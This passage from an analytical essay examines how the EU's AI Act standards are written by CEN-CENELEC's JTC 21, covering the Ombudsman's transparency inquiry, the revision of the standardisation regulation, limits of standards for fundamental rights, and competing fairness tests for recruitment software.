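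Head counts are also a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental coalition ECOS mostly just follows the work. All four receive EU money, but it has to cover a lot of work. The trade unions' average operating grant is €366,000 a year for all their standardisation work, not only AI. ANEC receives about €1.37 million. The Commission concedes that these organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

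The Commission defends industry's large role on the grounds that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of standards. These are good reasons to include companies, but weaker reasons to let them outnumber everyone else when the committee decides what counts as an acceptable error, because an error that rejects an applicant mostly harms the applicant, not the company.

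### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. Kamara drew attention to the case (1974/2025/MIK) in her lecture because she thought it relevant to standardisation requests under all the EU's digital laws, including the Cyber Resilience Act.

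CEN and CENELEC have strict confidentiality rules. Their internal regulations say that working documents "should not be made available" outside the participating bodies. When participants use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, the code of conduct forbids them from revealing who else attended, or those people's affiliations, without their consent. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for agendas, minutes and affiliations, officials replied that they did not hold them, although some of the same officials can log in to the committee's folders. Reading a document on someone else's platform may be legally different from holding it, but this distinction leaves the public with nobody to ask for these records.

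In their defence, CEN and CENELEC pointed to the public enquiry on each draft. They said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI work, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness. The newsletter, which the trade unions coordinate, had about 500 subscribers. These efforts help outsiders follow the work, but they do not show which company proposed a given clause or who opposed it.

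The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and such a rule would exclude the AI providers whose expertise JTC 21 needs. That is a fair reason not to require the declaration, but it does not explain why the committee could not publish a list of members and their employers, which would exclude nobody. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how publishing a list would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

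The Commission argued that the 2024 ruling on access to standards does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas, because a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it. It inferred that the ruling cannot create an overriding public interest in disclosing them. That is right about the ruling, but the access regulation also lets people invoke a public interest in documents that are not law. The European Ombudswoman was not satisfied. In an April 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had taken no position on such documents and asked for a meeting about what the Commission could legally require.

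The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and announced the outcome two days later. She found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standardisation bodies accountable, and that the standards undergo a meaningful review of their substance before the Commission approves them. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use its means to press those bodies for more transparency, and made a series of suggestions.

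The Ombudswoman's decision is the best evidence so far against the strongest reading of Kamara's argument, that private bodies would be writing rules with no effective public control. But the Ombudswoman oversees EU institutions, so she was judging the Commission's conduct, not that of CEN and CENELEC, and she cannot force either body to publish anything. She also largely shares Kamara's concern about transparency.

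### Changing the standardisation regulation

In autumn 2025 the Commission consulted on revising Regulation 1025/2012, which sets the rules for the whole system. In Luxembourg, Kamara went through the ideas under discussion, several of which addressed her own concerns. Small firms, consumers and other societal groups might get voting rights, and standardisation bodies might have to guarantee certain interests a minimum share of participation. The legally relevant content of standards would be free to read by default.

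Voting rights for underrepresented groups would be the biggest change, since national bodies now take the decisions alone, but they would help only groups that can afford to follow the work. According to the Commission's own consultation, groups are underrepresented mainly because they lack money and incentives, and also because specialist knowledge is scarce. A consumer organisation with a vote but no expert on machine learning would have to rely on others to judge a draft.

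Other proposals are in tension with her position. The Commission wanted a faster process, with quicker adoption of standards from international bodies such as ISO and IEC, but she doubts how well international standards fit EU law. A faster process also leaves less time for participation, as the shortcuts that CEN and CENELEC took in October 2025 showed. Another suggestion was to recognise more European standardisation organisations. That might reduce dependence on CEN and CENELEC, but any new private body would need the same safeguards.

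By early October 2026 the Commission had published a proposal to replace the regulation. Adach (2026) welcomed it in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written on behalf of the interest group OpenForum Europe. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree on a text. JTC 21 is trying to finish its standards before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, so it will probably write most of them under the current rules.

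## Whether technical standards can protect fundamental rights

If technical standards were unsuited to protecting people's rights, a more open and balanced JTC 21 would do little for job applicants. In her 2021 doctoral thesis, *Data Protection Standardisation*, Kamara found several good uses for standards in data protection law, but also limits that would remain even if all interests were fairly represented in the drafting.

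### What standards can do for a rights law

Kamara groups the uses of standards by whom they serve. Some uses serve the organisations that a law regulates. For example, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk, and a standard can specify which measures suit which risks. In her Luxembourg lecture, Kamara listed providers of AI systems among the organisations that standards can help in this way.

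Other standards serve the people whom the law protects. Kamara's example is Do Not Track, a World Wide Web Consortium specification that lets a browser signal to websites that the user does not want to be tracked. The GDPR lets people object by automated means to some uses of their data, and Kamara suggested that Do Not Track could serve this purpose.

Standards can also help the law itself work, and Kamara calls standards that do this "meta-rules". The GDPR, for instance, encourages certification schemes, but people learn little from a seal if every scheme has its own requirements and nobody recognises the result. With a common standard, certification bodies and public authorities can apply the same rules.

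The Commission's request for AI standards mostly concerns the regulated companies, although its item on conformity assessment is closer to a meta-rule. None of its ten areas gives job applicants a tool they can use themselves. Transparency comes closest, but Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to inform the employer that uses the software, not the applicant.

Kamara also distinguishes standards that facilitate a law from standards that enable it. A facilitating standard is useful but not essential to the law's goal, while an enabling standard is necessary, usually because the duty has a strong technical component, as with encryption. Formally, the AI Act's harmonised standards only facilitate the law, since a provider may prove conformity by its own means. But the legislators postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were late, which suggests they thought the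 law would not work well without the standards.

### Where standards fall short

Data protection law governs what someone does with personal data and why, whereas standards usually describe a product, a system or a process. Kamara argues that standards may therefore regulate only "peripheral components" of what the law covers. For example, a standard can require a surveillance camera to be able to blur faces, but it cannot determine whether a shop has a good reason to film its customers.

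Kamara (2023) described a similar gap in a talk, *Technical Standards to Achieve Data Protection by Design in Data Spaces*. A data space lets many organisations share data, but the existing design standards covered each organisation separately and did not address data moving between them.

This limit is less severe under the AI Act, because the essential requirements are about the AI system itself. It still matters for discrimination, because an employer decides which vacancies to use the software for, what score an applicant needs and whether anyone reads the rejected CVs. A standard written for the provider can influence those decisions through the instructions for use but cannot determine them.

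People also depend on companies choosing to follow a standard. A website can ignore a browser's Do Not Track signal unless the law or the technology enforces it. Kamara concluded that, without enforcement, such a standard might only communicate people's wishes. Job applicants have more protection because the AI Act binds the provider whether or not the provider uses a standard, but they cannot insist on the particular tests that a standard contains.

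Kamara raised her doubts about international standards and the neutrality of technical expertise mainly in relation to cybersecurity. They also apply to bias in AI, where experts disagree about what to measure.

### The privacy-by-design request

Before the AI Act, the EU had tried to base standards on a fundamental right in the Commission's 2015 request on privacy by design, which relied on Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission asked for at least one European standard on managing privacy in the design of security products, along with documents showing manufacturers how to apply it. Kamara noted that an earlier request, on radio-frequency tags, had treated privacy only as a side issue.

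Kamara doubted that the concept was ready for standardisation and criticised the timing of the request. The EU was still negotiating the GDPR, so the request relied mainly on a 1995 directive that the GDPR was about to replace. She also objected to the request's terminology, because the GDPR uses the term "data protection by design" and privacy and data protection are separate rights in the Charter. She reserved judgement on the standards themselves, which did not yet exist. She concluded that they might help companies comply, but that no company could rely on them alone, because each standard has a narrow scope.

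The main result, EN 17529, came out in May 2022, more than seven years after the request. CEN-CENELEC's *Data protection and privacy by design and by default* (2022) sets out what products and services should be able to do, such as erase data, limit how much they collect and let people object to its use. Manufacturers declare for themselves what level they have achieved. The drafters also extended the standard beyond the security industry to all sectors. A technical report on video surveillance followed in 2023, and Kamara listed another, on biometric access control, as still under development that October.

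CEN-CENELEC's *Discover new EN 17529 on data protection and privacy by design* (2022) called the standard a "perfect example" of how European standards can address European values. The standard gives manufacturers the guidance that Kamara found missing in 2017. It also illustrates her point about the periphery, because owning a product that can erase data does not oblige the owner to erase any.

The standard's legal weight is small. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, noted that nobody expected the Official Journal to cite it for the GDPR. A revision began in April 2026. According to DIN's *Data protection and privacy by design and by default*, the revision should ensure that "all relevant requirements of the GDPR are accurately reflected" and provide the basis for a certification scheme. This wording suggests that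 the first edition did not fully cover the GDPR, even though the regulation had been final for six years when the standard appeared.

This is not an encouraging precedent for JTC 21, which has to deal with many rights at once and has had less time. Mistakes also have greater consequences than in EN 17529, which only offers guidance, because a company that follows an AI standard cited in the Official Journal gets a presumption of conformity even if the standard is incomplete.

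### Bias in training data

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases, and to take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate them. It sets no method for measuring bias. In its request, the Commission asks for procedures that also address "proxy discrimination", which occurs when software relies on a seemingly neutral fact, such as a postcode, that is closely linked to something like ethnic origin.

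Davis and Schmidt (2025) found in *Standardised bias* that JTC 21 had approved two documents on bias: a technical report on data governance and a specification based on an ISO text about unwanted bias. Neither is a standard, and both avoid the disagreement over what bias is.

A small example shows why the disagreement is hard to avoid. It is an invented illustration and does not come from Kamara. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs through the recruitment company's software, and that everyone it shortlists is qualified:

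| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Shortlisted applicants | 40 | 20 |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 40% | 20% |
| Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 67% | 67% |

One reasonable test of fairness compares the shares of all male and all female applicants who are shortlisted. The software fails this test because a man is twice as likely as a woman to be shortlisted. It passes an equally reasonable test that looks only at qualified applicants, because it shortlists two-thirds of the qualified men and two-thirds of the qualified women.

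Correcting the first result creates new problems. If the software shortlisted 30 qualified people from each group, it would include every qualified woman but only half of the qualified men. The company could pass both tests by adding 20 unqualified women to the original shortlist, but then half the women on it would be unqualified, compared with none of the men. An engineer can calculate these outcomes but cannot determine from the calculations which one is acceptable.

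The second test also depends on who counts as qualified. Suppose the company labelled applicants as qualified based on past hiring decisions, and past recruiters had overlooked 15 qualified women. Then 45 women were qualified, and the software shortlisted only 20 of them, or 44%. The software now fails the test it seemed to pass, and a simple comparison of scores would not reveal the error in the labels. A standard under Article 10 could be very useful here by requiring providers to check where such labels came from.

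EU equality law does not fix in advance which of the two tests applies. A hiring practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the employer shows that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A court might first examine the shortlisting rates, then ask whether the employer's definition of a qualified applicant made sense for the job. A committee that prescribed one test for all recruitment software would leave no room for that second question.

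The damage would have a limit, though, because the presumption of conformity covers the AI Act's essential requirements, not equality law. An employer could still lose a discrimination case even if its software supplier had followed the standard. However, the standard might influence the court as evidence of good practice.

### What to leave to judges

Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, argue that standards cannot certify respect for fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and a judge must decide whether one has occurred. They cite COMPAS, software used in the United States to predict whether offenders will reoffend. Critics said it penalised African Americans by one measure of fairness, though it satisfied another.

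They would still let standards define the available measures, describe how to run a risk management system and give companies a common vocabulary. But they would not let standards prescribe which measure of fairness applies to a particular use, how much unfairness is acceptable or how much accuracy a provider should give up for fairness. They compare a threshold for unfairness to a permitted level of discrimination. Because harmonised standards have legal effects, they expect the drafters always to aim for thresholds, which makes such standards poorly suited to protecting rights.

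The contrast with product safety seems somewhat exaggerated. Committees have set limits on how often a machine may fail for decades, and in doing so they have also accepted that some people will get hurt. But people mostly agree about what an injury is, whereas the hiring example depends on first deciding what counts as unfair. Gornet and Maxwell are therefore right that a fairness threshold requires a different kind of judgement.

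However, leaving out the threshold has a drawback. If a standard lists several measures and lets the provider choose, the recruitment company has an obvious reason to report the one on which men and women do equally well. Gornet and Maxwell expect companies to do this. The company would then make a decision that would otherwise fall to a committee, where consumer groups at least have a seat. Drafters could reduce the problem by requiring providers to report several measures for each group and to record why they preferred one. That would give judges better evidence while still leaving the decision to them.

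Ho-Dac, a law professor and volunteer expert on France's AI standardisation committee, is more optimistic. Writing about the draft AI Act, she argued that standards should take account of fundamental rights because the dangers of high-risk AI are largely dangers to those rights. She wants standards to give providers methods for working out which rights a system might affect and for reducing the risk, but not to implement rights or balance them against each other. She accepts many criticisms of the standardisation process, but thinks they are reasons to fix it rather than to keep rights out of standards. She also remarks that private organisations are the first to point out their own lack of competence on rights, probably to avoid the subject.

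Kamara's position is closer to Gornet and Maxwell's than it first appears, since both would have standards supply methods and leave the final judgement to the law. Article 10 suits that approach fairly well, because it requires providers to look for bias and deal with it, not to guarantee that no applicant will suffer discrimination. It also fits her view that data protection standards can specify how to carry out a duty without replacing the law that imposes it.

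It is hard to write such a standard in a way that changes what companies do. Davis and Schmidt warn that CEN and CENELEC may produce something too vague to guide anyone, or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems and social values. Requirements to test, report and give reasons seem to be the best compromise, but a company could meet them and still sell software that treats women badly. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also thought that the Act and its standards were unlikely to answer the legal and political questions that the essential requirements raise.

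### Yeung and Shaw's two tracks

Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who heads a consultancy, would give the contested choices to a public body. Under their 2025 proposal, described in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would keep writing standards whose main purpose is to make products work together or to provide minimum levels of health and safety protection. The Commission would preside over the rest, which would be common specifications for products that affect many groups in different settings, including cases where people's interests conflict directly with the provider's or where the need to protect them is politically controversial.

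Yeung considers the JTC 21 standards a good example of the second track. She saw the missed deadline of August 2025 as an opportunity for the Commission to step in with a more open process, but the Commission did not take it. In 2023, Kamara had raised common specifications as a possibility for data spaces, though only as a question on a slide.

Under the proposal, the Commission, a public institution whose acts EU courts can review directly, would be responsible for choosing between fairness measures. The choice would be no easier, but this arrangement meets several of Kamara's concerns about accountability better than further improvements to the committee would.

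The main weakness of Yeung and Shaw's proposal is that standards are hard to sort into tracks. JTC 21 writes standards that apply across sectors, so one text on accuracy may cover both surgical robots and recruitment software. Surgical robots mainly raise safety issues, which Yeung and Shaw think the present system handles well, while recruitment software mainly raises rights issues. They acknowledge that the criteria for choosing a track need more work. The AI Act also treats common specifications as a temporary fallback, so the EU would have to amend it to make them the normal route.

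### The agreement with the Fundamental Rights Agency

CEN and CENELEC have brought more rights expertise into the existing process. In January 2026 they announced an agreement with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). According to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC sign a Memorandum of Understanding with FRA* (2026), the agency will advise on fundamental rights in JTC 21's work, and the agreement allows it to take part in discussions and submit contributions. The agreement runs for an initial three years, with yearly reviews. FRA says it will contribute its research findings and legal expertise on rights.

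This responds to a real gap. In its draft request of December 2022, which Ho-Dac quotes, the Commission already told CEN and CENELEC to gather "relevant expertise in the area of fundamental rights". A specialist from the agency could point out, for example, that equal results for qualified applicants mean little if past discrimination affected who was recorded as qualified. Engineers may well know this too, but the agency doesn't sell software, so it has no commercial interest in what the standards require.

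Under the agreement, the national standardisation bodies still adopt the standards, and the announcement does not mention any duty to follow the agency's advice or to explain why a draft departs from it. The agency also does not represent job applicants as a trade union or consumer group might. Its involvement does not resolve Gornet and Maxwell's objection either, because expert advice on discrimination is not a judgment on a particular case.

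The agency will have a second way to be heard, through the AI Act's advisory forum, which the Commission must consult before adopting common specifications. CEN-CENELEC notes that FRA, CEN and CENELEC hold three of the forum's five permanent seats. If the Commission proposed to replace a weak standard on bias, its official advisers would therefore include CEN and CENELEC, which wrote the standard, as well as the agency.

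The agreement came late for some of the standards. When CEN-CENELEC announced it on 19 January 2026, the public enquiry on the quality management standard was about to close. The agency had a better chance to influence the work on datasets, which was at a much earlier stage. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the agency succeeded unless CEN and CENELEC publish its contributions, which they did not promise to do in the announcement.
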